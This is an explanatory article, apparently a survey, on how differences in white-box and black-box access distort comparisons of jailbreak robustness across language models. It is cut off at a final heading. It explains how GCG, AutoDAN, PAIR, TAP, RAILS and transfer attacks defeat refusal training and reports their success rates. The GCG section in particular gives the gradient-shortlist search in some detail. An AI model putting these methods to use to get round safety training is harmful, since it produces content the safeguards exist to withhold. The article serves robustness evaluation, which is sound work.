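# White-box and black-box access as a confound in comparisons of jailbreak robustness between language models

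## What does a jailbreak comparison measure, and what can the attacker see?

A jailbreak is an input that gets a language model to produce content its developer trained it to refuse. Researchers measure how well models resist jailbreaks by counting how often attacks succeed, and they rank the models by the results. But they often use different attacks on different models. Anyone can download some models and inspect every number inside them, while others are available only through a company's interface, where an outsider can do little more than type requests and read replies. Attacks that read a model's internals work only on the downloadable models. A model may therefore rank poorly because it is easy to break, or because the people who tested it had better tools.

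### Refusal and the attack success rate

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word), picks one, and repeats. Developers first train it on a very large body of text, which makes it good at continuing any text, harmful or harmless. They then train it on example refusals and ratings of its replies until it refuses requests for things like malware. The model keeps most of what it learned in the first stage, and refusing is only a learned tendency to produce one continuation over others. Jailbreaks exploit the fact that an unusual enough prompt can make another continuation more likely.

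The usual yardstick is the attack success rate, or ASR: the share of harmful requests for which an attack gets a response judged to comply. An evaluator takes $N$ harmful requests $P_1, \dots, P_N$. The attack $a$ turns each request into a prompt, the model $m$ replies, and a judge $J$ (a person or a program) returns 1 if the reply complies with the request and 0 if it does not:

$$\mathrm{ASR}(m,a)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} J\big(m(a(P_i)),\,P_i\big)$$

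The judge compares the reply with the original request, not with the prompt the model received. According to *SoK*, a survey of jailbreak research by Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), this is because an attack may disguise a request so thoroughly that its intent no longer shows on the surface.

If an attack gets compliant replies to 46 of 200 requests, its attack success rate (ASR) is 23%. Because the 200 requests are a sample, another 200 from the same source could plausibly give anywhere from 17% to 29%. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) builds on this point by distinguishing the ASR, which is an estimate, from the estimand, the exact quantity it is meant to estimate. Here the estimand is the probability that an attack succeeds under a given threat model, which specifies the attacker's goals, knowledge, access and budget.

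Papers calculate attack success rate (ASR) in different ways. Mazeika, Phan and colleagues (2024), in *HarmBench*, a widely used benchmark, define it as the share of attack prompts that work, while Chouldechova and colleagues use the share of requests that an attacker eventually gets answered. If an attack writes five prompts for each of ten requests, and eight of the 50 prompts work, spread over four requests, the first method gives 16% and the second 40%. Retries matter even more. Chouldechova and colleagues calculate that a request with a 1% chance of success on each try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, without any change to the attack.

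The ASR also depends on how the replies are judged. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) ran eight attacks on three open-weight models and scored the replies in several ways. Attacks that translate a request into a language with little training data had a mean ASR of 96.0% when the judge matched keywords, and 2.7% when a language model graded the replies against a scoring guide. Changing the number and arrangement of attempts was enough to reverse the ranking of two other attacks. The system prompt, the background text that sets a model's role, also affects the ASR. In *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) kept one attack fixed on Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023, and changed only the system prompt. The ASR rose from 2% to 58%, though the new prompt had nothing to do with safety.

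All of these can distort a comparison, but an evaluator can in principle keep them the same for every model. Access is harder to keep the same, because each model's developer decides what access to give.

### What the attacker can see

Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, is an open-weight model, which means anyone can download its weights (parameters) and run it. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 are closed models, which outsiders can use only through an interface the developer controls.

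*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) borrows three labels for access from software testing. White-box access is access to the weights, and so to everything one can compute from them. Grey-box access gives some internal signal but not the weights. Black-box access is only the ability to send text and read the reply. Finer categories are more useful for jailbreaks, since attacks depend on particular signals.

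An attacker who has a model's weights can compute gradients, which estimate how a change at each position in the prompt would raise or lower the probability of a reply the attacker has chosen in advance. The attacker can then use these estimates to find promising edits instead of guessing, as in GCG, the best-known gradient attack. An attacker with their own copy of the model also has no fee per query and no account to lose, and nobody monitors their queries.

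An attacker who can see all the token probabilities but not the gradients can still score any prompt exactly, by multiplying the probabilities of the tokens in the wanted reply. The attacker loses only the gradients' hint about which edit to try next. If an edit raises the chance of compliance from one in a million to one in a hundred thousand, the attacker can see the change at once from the score, whereas someone reading only text would almost certainly see a refusal both times.

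Closed interfaces that return token probabilities tend to return only a few, as logarithms (log-probabilities). OpenAI's *Create chat completion*, the reference page for one of its interfaces, sets the limit at the 20 most likely tokens for each position in the reply, so an attacker doesn't see the probability of any token ranked lower. Support also varies by model. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers can request log-probabilities only if they set the model's reasoning effort to "none". GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna offer that setting but GPT-6 Astra does not, so an attacker's access can differ between two models from the same company.

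Prefilling lets an attacker write the opening words of the model's reply, which the model then continues. This can matter a good deal when a refusal would normally come in the first sentence. Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response for greater output control*, written for earlier Claude models, recommended the technique to ordinary customers as a way to skip preambles and enforce an output format. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2 migration guide* now lists prefilling among the requests that return an error, but anyone who runs an open-weight model can still do it. Prefilling doesn't expose the model's internals, so a study could allow it and fairly describe its attacker as black-box. Xu and colleagues rule it out in their threat model, so the two studies would be testing different attackers under the same name.

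At the next level of access, the attacker sends text and sees only the model's text reply. Each reply shows whether the model complied and how it worded its answer, which is enough for a kind of search. In PAIR, which Park and colleagues use as their black-box attack, a second language model reads the target's replies and keeps rewriting the prompt. An attack that uses only the target's text replies is a query-only attack.

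At the bottom of the scale, the attacker gets no information from the target while searching. In a transfer attack, the attacker optimises the attack on another model, the surrogate, and then tries it on the target. In a direct attack, the attacker optimises it on the same model it is tested on. *Risk Under Pressure* (2026) reports a transfer experiment with GCG, which needs weights and so cannot run directly on a closed system. The researchers built their attack text on the open-weight model Tulu3-8B-DPO and then tried it on Qwen3-8B, which stood in for a closed target. The attacker in such a test can see everything inside the surrogate but nothing inside the target. The attack may fail only because the two models respond differently to the same odd text.

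Published labels do not always show which of these situations applies. Park and colleagues classify LAA, an attack guided by log-probabilities, as grey-box, whereas the survey by Xu and colleagues lists it under black-box query access with a surrogate model. Casper and colleagues count fine-tuning a model on one's own data as white-box access, but *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) counts it as grey-box. To compare two results, a reader has to know which signals the attack used in each.

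### Why a success rate is only a lower bound

An ASR records what the tested attacks achieved. A developer or a regulator usually wants to know something else, namely how often the best available attack would succeed. Write $A_C$ for the set of all attacks that are possible with access $C$. The vulnerability of model $m$ to an attacker with that access is then

$$V_C(m)=\max_{a\in A_C}\mathrm{ASR}(m,a),$$

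and the ASR of any single attack in the set is at most $V_C(m)$. Nobody can compute the maximum, because the number of possible prompts is far too large to search. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* makes the same point about black-box testing in general: sampling cannot cover the space of inputs efficiently, so results depend on which techniques the evaluator happened to try.

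An attacker who has the weights can also run any black-box attack, so $V_C(m)$, which is a maximum over attacks, can only stay level or rise as access improves. A particular white-box attack can still do worse than a particular black-box one. In their 2024 work on HarmBench, Mazeika and colleagues trained a model, R2D2, specifically to withstand GCG. Across all the text requests in the benchmark, GCG succeeded against R2D2 5.5% of the time with full access to the weights. TAP, in which another language model proposes and prunes prompts using only text, succeeded 60.8% of the time. On the subset of standard requests, the rates were 0.0% for GCG and 76.5% for TAP. An evaluator who ran only GCG would have concluded that R2D2 was almost impossible to jailbreak.

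Measured ASRs are lower bounds, so ranking models by them can be misleading. If model A has an ASR of 40% under one attack and model B has 25% under another, B might still be more vulnerable. The true figures could be 45% for A and 70% for B, and both measurements would still be valid lower bounds.

However, the bound assumes a reliable judge. A judge that mistakes harmless replies for compliance can push an ASR above the true success rate. Chouldechova and colleagues give an example in which two systems both have a true success probability of 0.5, and a judge classifies about 80% of each system's replies correctly. The balance of false positives and false negatives differs between the systems, so their expected ASRs are 0.60 and 0.46.

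### Access as a confound

A confound is a factor that differs between the things being compared and also affects the outcome, so its effect can be mistaken for theirs. For example, if doctors give a new drug mainly to younger patients and an old one mainly to older patients, better survival on the new drug may be due to the patients' age. The standard remedy is to assign patients to drugs at random, but evaluators comparing jailbreak robustness can't randomly assign whether a model such as Claude Fable 5.2 is open-weight.

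A developer affects a model's ASR in two ways. Safety training affects how readily the model refuses. The decision whether to release the weights determines which attacks anyone can run, and the ASR depends on which attack is used. Readers can't tell from the ASR alone how much each contributed.

HarmBench shows the first route clearly. Its main results table has 16 columns of attacks and baselines. Eight are blank for every closed model, including all the attacks that use the target's own gradients, while most open-weight models have results in all 16. Because the table shows these blanks, readers can restrict the comparison to the columns that both groups share. The comparison can mislead if someone instead averages whatever results each model has, or quotes each model's worst result.

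The two routes can also be correlated. According to the same source, OpenAI's models of that time had extensive safety training, while Mistral 7B, an open-weight model, was trained without specific safety measures (Llama 2, also open-weight, had several rounds of manual red-teaming). A gap between open-weight and closed models in 2024 could therefore reflect a real difference in training as well as a difference in access, so it would be a mistake to treat the whole gap as either an artefact or a real difference in robustness.

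Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights and also serves an identical copy through a closed interface under another name. One team runs a gradient attack on the downloaded weights and reports an attack success rate (ASR) of 40%. Another tries a transfer attack through the interface and reports 10%. (The figures are invented.) Because the models are identical, the 30-point gap comes from the difference in access and the attacks it allowed. Published rankings compare different models, so their order can reflect both the models and the attackers' access. Whether to separate the two depends partly on what the comparison is meant to measure. Access is a confound when measuring how well safety training worked, but it may be part of the risk when deciding whether to release weights.

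Behind a closed interface, the provider may also add filters that block requests or replies before the model's own refusals come into play, and testers often cannot remove them. Mazeika and colleagues met such filters on the Claude and Gemini models they tested, and concluded that they could not directly measure the robustness of the underlying models. Casper and colleagues describe this as a general limit of black-box access, which hides a system's components. Providers still use such filters; Claude Fable 5.2, for example, runs safety classifiers that can decline a request. Anthropic lets developers have declined requests re-run automatically on Claude Opus 4.8 or Claude Opus 5, so a tester who turns that option on could score a reply that Claude Fable 5.2 did not write.

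## How do attacks use gradients and token probabilities?

Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG) adds a suffix of tokens to a harmful request and edits the suffix repeatedly until the model becomes likely to agree. Zou, Wang and colleagues (2023) introduced the attack in *Universal and Transferable Adversarial Attacks on Aligned Language Models*, and researchers still test models with it. GCG uses gradients to select edits that might help and token probabilities to check whether they do. An attacker who lacks one of these signals can't carry out the step that depends on it.

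### What GCG tries to make likely

GCG scores each suffix by how likely the model is to begin its reply with a fixed opening that agrees to the request and restates it. This assumes that a model that begins this way will probably go on to answer. Scoring suffixes by whether the model complied would work poorly, because almost every suffix fails and the score would rarely distinguish better suffixes from worse ones.

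Zou and colleagues considered targeting a complete harmful answer, but a request has many possible answers and the attacker would have to pick one in advance. If the attacker targets only a first word of agreement, the suffix might change the subject to something harmless, and the model would agree to that instead.

Write $x$ for the whole prompt, including the suffix, and $y_1,\dots,y_H$ for the tokens of the target opening. The loss, which GCG tries to lower, is the negative log-probability of the opening:

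$$\mathcal{L}(x)=-\sum_{i=1}^{H}\log p\,(y_i \mid x,\,y_1,\dots,y_{i-1})$$

Suppose the opening has three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.001, 0.5 and 0.8. The probability of the whole opening is 0.0004 and the loss is 7.8. If an edit to the suffix doubles the first probability, the loss falls to 7.1, although the opening is still very unlikely to appear.

The loss is only a proxy for compliance, so a model can still be jailbroken when the loss stays high. This happened with R2D2, the model that resisted GCG but not TAP. During training, Mazeika and colleagues penalised the model for giving any probability to GCG's target openings and rewarded it for producing a fixed refusal. Afterwards GCG could not reduce the loss very far, which left it without the signal that guides its search. TAP still worked because it searches using ratings of the replies and does not depend on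 that loss.

### How one gradient scores every swap

Zou and colleagues used suffixes of 20 tokens. With a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the size of Llama 2's, there are about $10^{90}$ possible suffixes. GCG changes one token at a time, so each step has 20 × 32,000 = 640,000 possible swaps. Running the model on all of them would give the exact loss for each, but would take far too long to repeat at every step.

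The gradient offers a shortcut. A language model turns each token into a list of numbers, its embedding, by looking it up in a table. A forward pass runs the prompt through the model and gives the loss. A backward pass then works back from the loss to the embeddings and computes how the loss would respond to a small change in each number. The result is one gradient vector $g_r$ for each suffix position $r$. If the token now at that position has embedding $E_a$, then replacing it with a token whose embedding is $E_v$ changes the loss by roughly

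$$\Delta_{r,v}\approx (E_v-E_a)\cdot g_r$$

In a simplified example with two-number embeddings (real ones have thousands), the current token is $(1,0)$, the candidate is $(0,1)$ and the gradient is $(0.5,-0.3)$. The estimated change in the loss is $-0.5-0.3=-0.8$. A fall of that size would make the target opening about 2.2 times as likely. To score another candidate, the attacker puts that candidate's row of the embedding table into the same formula, without running the model again. One backward pass therefore gives an approximate score for all 640,000 swaps.

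An attacker who can only send text learns about one candidate per query. At one query a second, trying all 640,000 candidates for a single edit would take more than a week. If a candidate has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a compliant reply, learning whether the model complied provides only about 0.00002 bits of information on average, compared with one bit for a fair coin toss, though the wording of a refusal can provide more.

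### From shortlist to finished suffix

The gradient estimate is most reliable for tiny changes to an embedding, but swapping one token for another is usually a large change. The estimate also doesn't capture exactly how the new token will combine with the others. GCG therefore uses the scores only to shortlist replacement tokens.

In the original experiments, the shortlist held the 256 best-scoring tokens at each of the 20 positions, or 5,120 swaps. GCG picked 512 of these at random, ran the model forward on each to get its exact loss, and kept the swap with the lowest loss. It then computed new gradients for the next round, because changing one token alters the scores of all the others. A full run had 500 rounds and needed 256,000 exact loss evaluations.

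For an attacker who already has the probabilities, gradients narrow the search. Without gradients, the attacker can still evaluate 512 swaps exactly, but has to draw them from all 640,000 instead of from the shortlist. Suppose that 100 of the swaps would help a lot and that the shortlist contains half of them (both figures are invented). A batch from the shortlist would then contain five good swaps on average, while a batch drawn from all the swaps would contain 0.08, or about one good swap every 12 or 13 rounds. An attacker who also lacks probabilities cannot evaluate the swaps exactly, and so cannot tell which of 512 refused prompts came closest to succeeding.

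Gradient access alone doesn't make an attack strong. Zou and colleagues compared GCG with three other gradient methods on Llama 2 7B, a model from 2023, so the figures are dated. When each method optimised a separate suffix for each request, PEZ and GBDA never succeeded, AutoPrompt succeeded on 45% of requests, and GCG on 56%. The gap between AutoPrompt and GCG widened to 36% against 88% when a single suffix had to work on 25 requests at once. AutoPrompt differs from GCG mainly in choosing one position in advance at each step and considering swaps only there. A low attack success rate (ASR) from a white-box attack may therefore mean that the optimiser was weak.

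To find one suffix for 25 requests, GCG sums the losses and gradients across requests. It starts with one request and adds another only when the current suffix works on all those already included. The resulting suffix also worked on 84% of 100 requests not used in the search. GCG can optimize a suffix against several models in the same way, which is how the researchers built suffixes to try on closed models.

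### Attacks that use probabilities but no gradients

GCG's suffixes tend to look like gibberish, so a filter that flags improbable text can catch them. In *AutoDAN*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023) set out to generate readable attack prompts automatically. They argued that gradients are a poor guide to changes of wording, so they used a genetic algorithm, which combines and alters existing prompts to find better ones.

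AutoDAN starts with a jailbreak prompt written by a person and uses a language model to rewrite it in many ways, which creates the population. It gives every prompt a fitness score $S$, which is GCG's loss with the sign reversed. A few of the fittest prompts pass unchanged into the next generation. AutoDAN picks the parents of the rest at random, weighting each prompt by $e^{S}$, which equals the probability of the target opening because $S$ is the logarithm of that probability. A prompt that makes the opening ten times as probable as another is therefore ten times as likely to be picked as a parent, even if the model would refuse both.

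AutoDAN then swaps sentences between parent prompts and uses a language model to reword some of the offspring. It also scores each word by the average fitness of the prompts that contain it, smoothed over the current and previous rounds. The highest-scoring words replace near-synonyms in other prompts.

Without token probabilities, an attacker could still generate variants, mix their sentences and check the replies for common refusal phrases, which is how AutoDAN decides when to stop. But as long as the model refused every prompt, all the prompts would get the same score, so the choice of parent prompts would be random and every word would score the same.

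Xu and colleagues classify AutoDAN as white-box, like GCG, even though it never computes a gradient. An interface that returned the probability of any requested token would be enough to run it. An interface that returns only the 20 most likely tokens may not be enough, because the target opening can easily fall outside them early in the search.

The stochastic few-shot method shows how the same attack can need different access in different studies. An attacking language model writes test prompts by imitating a handful of earlier prompts, and the more successful a prompt was, the more likely it is to be chosen as an example. *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models* (Perez, Huang and colleagues, 2022) introduced the method to get offensive replies from a chatbot with 280 billion parameters. This version needed only the text of the replies, which a classifier scored by how likely they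 were to be offensive. A prompt whose reply scored 0.9 was about 3,000 times as likely to become an example as one whose reply scored 0.1.

The chatbot was an easy target, which helped the attack. Of the first half a million questions, which were written without any examples, 18,444 (3.7%) got an offensive reply. If a model complied only once in a million attempts, there would be a 61% chance that half a million questions produced no success, and the classifier would then have little to go on.

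HarmBench changes how the stochastic few-shot attack chooses its examples. Its version uses the probability that the target model assigns to a chosen string, so it can separate promising prompts from hopeless ones before any of them succeeds. Without these probabilities, the attacking model can still write prompts, but nothing guides it towards better examples. The HarmBench table has no stochastic few-shot results for closed models, although the original version of the attack could run on any chatbot. This gap comes from the way the researchers implemented the method, as well as from the models' interfaces.

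### What gradient attacks cost

According to Xu and colleagues, log-probability feedback makes a search efficient, but attacks built on it take a lot of compute. Both can be true because each evaluation gives the attacker a lot of information, but the search needs a great many evaluations.

Mazeika and colleagues needed 20 minutes on an A100, a data-centre processor, to produce one GCG test case for a model with 7 billion parameters. At that speed, producing one test case for each of HarmBench's 400 text requests would take about 133 hours. The time GCG takes also influenced how they trained R2D2, which involved updating eight test cases in each of 500 rounds. Building those 4,000 test cases from scratch would have taken more than 1,300 processor-hours. The researchers instead kept a pool of 180 test cases and slightly improved a few of them in each round, so the whole training run took 128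 processor-hours.

An attacker can save time by optimising one suffix for many requests, but this tends to work less well than optimising a suffix for each request. In HarmBench, the version of GCG that uses a shared suffix had an ASR of 21.2% on Llama 2 7B, compared with 32.5% for the version that uses individual suffixes. On Llama 2 70B, the ASRs were 10.8% and 37.5%.

Computing requirements may also explain some gaps in the results for open-weight models. The HarmBench table has no results for six gradient attacks, including GCG, on Qwen 72B Chat and Mixtral 8x7B. Anyone could download both models, so access was not the obstacle. A backward pass needs considerably more memory than a forward pass, because the computer has to keep intermediate results from each layer. The table does include results on both models for AutoDAN and stochastic few-shot, which need only forward passes. The researchers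 also left out two methods that exceeded their computing budget. Model size can't be the whole explanation, since they ran all six gradient attacks on Llama 2 70B.

These gaps can mislead readers even when every model in the comparison is open-weight. For example, HarmBench did not run GCG directly on Qwen 72B Chat, but it did on Qwen 14B Chat. If readers compare each model's highest ASR in the HarmBench table, the larger model looks safer, at 56.3% (under a transfer version of TAP) against 62.9% for the smaller one (under GCG). On the attacks that were run on both models, the highest rates are nearly equal, at 56.3% for the larger model and 55.5% for the smaller. Both models date from 2023, so this example is only an illustration, but the problem could recur wherever testers can run gradient attacks on small models and not on large ones.

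### Faster gradients

Much of the recent work on jailbreaks has moved away from white-box methods. Of the 34 attacks that Xu and colleagues list, six need full white-box access, all from 2023 or 2024. The eight from 2025 all work without the target's weights, although one, DualBreach, uses a surrogate model. The survey covers a selection of attacks, so these counts are a rough guide to where researchers have put their effort.

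Researchers have continued to work on gradient methods, partly to reduce the compute they need. *Fast Adversarial Attacks with Gradient Prediction* (2026), by Ciosek, Felicioni and colleagues, replaces GCG's backward pass with a prediction based on the model's hidden states, the sets of numbers its layers produce as it processes a prompt. The researchers ran ordinary GCG on 80 HarmBench requests and recorded the hidden states and true gradients. They added random variations to get 16,640 examples, then fitted a linear formula that estimates the gradients from the hidden states.

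The predicted gradients decide only which swaps go on the shortlist. GCG still computes the exact loss of each swap in the batch and keeps the best, so a poor prediction can waste evaluations but can't make a bad swap look good. The researchers tested this version on three open-weight models with between 3 and 7 billion parameters, released in 2023, 2024 and 2025:

| Model | ASR with exact gradients | ASR with predicted gradients |
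|---|---:|---:|
| Llama 2 7B (2023) | 17.2% | 19.4% |
| Qwen2.5-3B (2024) | 49.4% | 50.9% |
| Qwen3-4B (2025) | 5.0% | 4.4% |

The differences in these HarmBench results are well within the margin of error, but the new version produced roughly 1.5 to 3 times as many suffixes per second. This speedup is larger than one might expect, because Zou and colleagues found that exact evaluations accounted for most of GCG's computation, and gradient prediction still requires those evaluations. The speedup may depend on the batch size and on how the code handles each step.

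Gradient prediction lets the attack run with less computation, but the attack still requires the same access. The attacker needs true gradients to fit the formula and hidden states at every step afterwards, and closed interfaces normally provide neither. Ciosek and colleagues fitted a separate formula for each model, and an updated model may need a new one.

Their results show how much the ASR depends on the attacker's budget, even with full access. They ran GCG for only 25 steps instead of 500, which took around ten seconds per suffix on an A100. On Llama 2 7B, this gave an ASR of 17.2% with exact gradients. Mazeika and colleagues spent 20 minutes per test case and got 31.9% on the same 320 requests. Some of the successes in the 25-step run may not have depended on gradients, since suffixes of random tokens, with no search, worked on 8.1% of the requests.

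The budget also matters for Qwen3-4B, the newest of the three models. Ciosek and colleagues changed its embeddings directly, which avoids the difficult search over tokens. With ten steps of exact gradients, they got harmful replies to 35.6% of the HarmBench requests that the model otherwise refused. GCG, which does search over tokens, had a success rate of only 5.0%, and it had no successes on the 100 requests of another benchmark, JailbreakBench. GCG's results alone would therefore understate how vulnerable the model is to attackers who have its weights. The embedding attack can't be typed into a chat window, because the altered embeddings match no real text, but someone running their own copy of the model can use it.

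## How well do attacks built on one model work on another?

Attackers can use methods such as GCG against a closed model only by transfer. They optimise a prompt on one or more surrogate models, then try it unchanged on the target. The prompt works only if the target shares the weakness it exploits in the surrogates.

Evaluators often attack open-weight models directly but test closed models with attacks built on other models. The two sets of results would be roughly comparable if attacks stayed nearly as effective when transferred. In published results, the loss of effectiveness ranges from almost none to almost total, and researchers can only partly explain why.

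### The 2023 results on closed models

Zou and colleagues optimised two suffixes on Vicuna 7B and 13B, and a third on those models plus two Guanaco models, all open-weight. They optimised each suffix to work on 25 requests, then tested the suffixes with 388 other requests on five closed models of the time. Without a suffix, GPT-3.5 complied with 1.8% of the requests and GPT-4 with 8.0%. The best single suffix for each model raised these rates to 47.4% and 34.5%. When the researchers tried up to four suffixes on each request and counted any success, the rates were 86.6% for GPT-3.5, 66.0% for Google's PaLM-2 and 46.9% for GPT-4, but only 2.1% for Claude 2.

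How well the suffixes in Zou and colleagues' paper transferred seems to have depended on which models they were built on. Using the Guanaco models as well as Vicuna raised success on Claude 1 from 2.6% to 37.6% but lowered it on GPT-4 from 34.5% to 29.1%. Zou and colleagues suggested that the suffixes might have worked so well on OpenAI's models because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's replies. The paper's title nonetheless called the attacks "universal and transferable", and many researchers came to believe that a suffix built cheaply on a small open-weight model would break most other models too. If that were true, keeping weights private would offer little protection against jailbreaks.

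Attack success on the closed models rose during the first half of a suffix search and then began to fall, even though the loss on the surrogates did not get worse. The suffix was probably adapting to quirks that only the surrogates had.

### Tests on a wider set of models

In *Investigating Adversarial Trigger Transfer in Large Language Models* (2025), Meade, Patel and Reddy tested whether attacks transfer between models, using 13 open-weight models. They took three sets of surrogate models from the 2023 work and optimised three suffixes on each set. They then sent 25 requests with and without each suffix and measured how much the suffix raised the attack success rate. They had optimised the suffixes on the same 25 requests, which should have made success easier.

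Six of the 13 models had learned to refuse through preference optimisation, which trains a model on comparisons between better and worse replies. On those six, the average rise was close to zero for every set of surrogates. The suffixes worked on some of the other models, such as MPT-7B-Chat. AutoDAN and BEAST (a search that uses token probabilities but not gradients) also transferred inconsistently and did particularly badly on the six.

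The difference doesn't seem to come from errors in reproducing the original attack. When Meade and colleagues repeated the 2023 procedure more exactly, they got similar results on MPT-7B-Chat and on three of the surrogates. They also reproduced the transfer to GPT-3.5, but saw little transfer to GPT-4. They found none to Llama 2 7B, for which the 2023 paper had reported no transfer result. Their main runs averaged about 1,730 steps, compared with 500 in the original, so some of those suffixes may have fit their surrogates too closely. But the repeat used 500 steps and still failed on Llama 2.

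Some of the failures occurred because GCG is weak against these targets. Even suffixes optimised directly on Llama 2 13B raised its ASR by only 4 percentage points on average. Suffixes also didn't transfer between Llama 2 7B and 13B in either direction, although the two models come from the same family.

*Stronger Universal and Transfer Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, a 2024 workshop paper, reached nearly the opposite conclusion, that a GCG suffix is inherently transferable even when the search uses one model and one request. The two findings may be compatible, because the workshop paper illustrates its claim with its best suffix, while Meade and colleagues averaged over three runs and did not deny that transferable suffixes exist. An attacker can search many times and keep the best suffix, if they can recognise it, whereas an evaluator who runs the search once or twice will get a result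 closer to the average.

### Loosening the objective

GCG's objective may make transfer harder. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Guiding not Forcing* that it imposes two constraints that a jailbreak does not need. It requires the model to begin with one fixed opening, although nothing in the prompt calls for it and a compliant reply could begin in many other ways. It also penalises every departure from that opening, including small formatting differences near its end, where models typically format text differently. A prompt that meets these constraints on the surrogate may work because of features that other models lack.

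Yang and colleagues removed the first constraint by including the wanted opening in the prompt, and the second by scoring only the opening's first tokens. They optimised prompts on Llama 3 8B using 20 HarmBench requests, then tested them with 200 requests on seven other models, all from 2023 or 2024. Removing both constraints raised the average attack success rate (ASR) from 18.4% to 50.3%. Removing only the first raised it to 44.8%, but removing only the second did not help (14.1%).

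The gains were uneven. Success on Vicuna 7B rose from 17.8% to 88.2%, and on Qwen2 7B from 31.5% to 87.5%. These two models account for more than half of the rise in the average. On GPT-4, success rose only from 5.8% to 13.5%.

It is also unclear how much of the gain comes from better transfer and how much from the new prompts being stronger on every model. With Llama 3 as the surrogate, the new objective raised the ASR on Llama 3 itself from 31.5% to 85.2%. The average transfer rate barely changed as a share of the surrogate's rate, from 58% to 59%. With Llama 2 as the surrogate, however, that share rose from 40% to 64%.

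### RAILS and the choice of surrogates

Gradients limit which surrogates an attacker can easily combine. GCG adds up the surrogates' scores for each possible token, which is simple only when the models divide text into the same tokens. Nurlanov, Schmidt and Bernard (2026), in *Jailbreaking LLMs Without Gradients or Priors*, avoid this problem with RAILS, a search that uses only token probabilities. RAILS swaps tokens at random, computes the loss of each candidate and continues from the best one. Each surrogate can tokenise the candidate text in its own way, so the attacker can add up losses from models with different vocabularies. The search gives more weight to surrogates it has not yet jailbroken.

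RAILS also adds a large fixed penalty to the loss once the model's most likely reply departs from the wanted opening. This pushes the search to get the first tokens right before later ones. RAILS keeps a record of all the candidates because the one with the lowest loss doesn't always produce a harmful reply. It tests 100 varied candidates on the surrogate and sends up to 20 of the successful ones to the target.

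In direct attacks on the 2023 model Llama 2 7B, RAILS had an attack success rate of 90.2%, compared with 43.9% for GCG, a figure taken from earlier work. When Nurlanov and colleagues gave both methods equal compute and suffixes of the same length, RAILS's basic random search succeeded on 42% of requests and GCG on 45%, a difference within the margin of error. The full version of RAILS reached 80% in that test. Most of its advantage came from choosing among recorded candidates, which someone using GCG could also do. In a direct attack, this selection amounts to many extra tries on the target.

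For transfer, the headline results are 82.9% on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 51.2% on Gemini 1.5 Pro and 22.0% on GPT-4 Turbo. All three targets date from 2023 or 2024, and a request counts as broken if any of up to 20 prompts worked. The first two results come from one set of surrogates and the third from another:

| Surrogates | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4 Turbo |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Vicuna | 51.2% | 4.9% | 9.8% |
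| Qwen | 70.7% | 22.0% | 9.8% |
| Llama 2 | 68.3% | 31.7% | 14.6% |
| Llama 3 | 51.2% | 22.0% | 14.6% |
| Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen | 82.9% | 51.2% | 12.2% |
| Llama 3, Vicuna and Qwen | 61.0% | 41.5% | 22.0% |

Attacks built on Llama 2, Vicuna and Qwen together clearly did better on GPT-3.5 Turbo and Gemini than attacks built on any one of the three, but not on GPT-4 Turbo. When Llama 3 replaced Llama 2 in the set, success on GPT-4 Turbo rose from 12.2% to 22.0%, while success on the other two targets fell. Nurlanov and colleagues attribute the rise to more varied tokenisers, but both sets contain three models and differ only in that replacement. The percentages are all consistent with a test of 41 requests, in which case the rise was from five requests to nine, small enough to be chance.

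Reporting the best surrogate set for each target gives a somewhat higher success rate than an attacker would get by choosing one set in advance, because the attacker can't know which set will work best before trying the target. The choice of surrogates can also change which closed model looks more vulnerable. GPT-4 Turbo looks more vulnerable than Gemini 1.5 Pro when Vicuna is the only surrogate, but less vulnerable with any of the other five choices in the table.

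### Results on newer models

New attacks still often transfer best to older models. *TAO-Attack* (2026), which refines GCG and uses Vicuna 7B as the surrogate, reports 82% on GPT-3.5 Turbo but low rates on GPT-4 Turbo and two Gemini models. *SlotGCG* (2026) also optimised tokens on Vicuna 7B, but it reports effective transfer to models including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

*JailBound* (2026) reports that prompts optimised on Qwen2.5 14B transferred to Claude Sonnet 4.5, a closed model from 2025, at an average rate of 20.8%, much lower than for several open-weight targets. The paper lists filters around the model, its size and its safety training as possible causes, but the experiment can't separate them.

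Attacks that use images transferred less well. In *Toward Universal and Transferable Jailbreak Attacks on Vision-Language Models* (2026), the researchers optimised images on a surrogate model with 7 billion parameters. GPT-5 complied with 24% of the test requests without an attack image and 26% with one. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate fell from 30% to 20% with the image. The researchers suspect that the surrogate was too small, but they lacked the computing power to test a much larger one.

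Readable prompts can transfer much better. *ICON* (2026) builds conversations that lead up to the harmful request. Its prompts that had already broken Claude 4.5 succeeded 95.9% of the time on GPT-4o and 92.3% on Llama 4. These rates exclude prompts that failed on Claude, so the rates over all requests would be lower. For example, if an attack broke the surrogate on half of the requests and 90% of those prompts then worked on the target, the rate over all requests would be 45%.

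Even readable attacks work better on some developers' models than on others. *ContextualJailbreak* (2026) took 40 conversational attacks evolved on one open-weight model and tried them unchanged on closed models. Claude Opus refused 26 outright and Claude Sonnet 25, while the OpenAI and Google models refused between none and four. Using the same attacks on every target removes one source of unfairness, but the open-weight model may have resembled some targets more than others.

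Xu and colleagues found that LAA, the attack guided by log-probabilities, had the highest average transfer rate, about 43%. Several other attacks, including PAIR, had a higher average success rate on the targets than on the surrogates, the models on which the attacker built the prompts. A target can therefore be easier to break than the surrogate, so the success rate on the surrogate is not an upper limit on the rate on the target.

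None of these tests covers a model as recent as Claude Fable 5.2, so current transfer rates could be higher or lower.

### Why some attacks carry over

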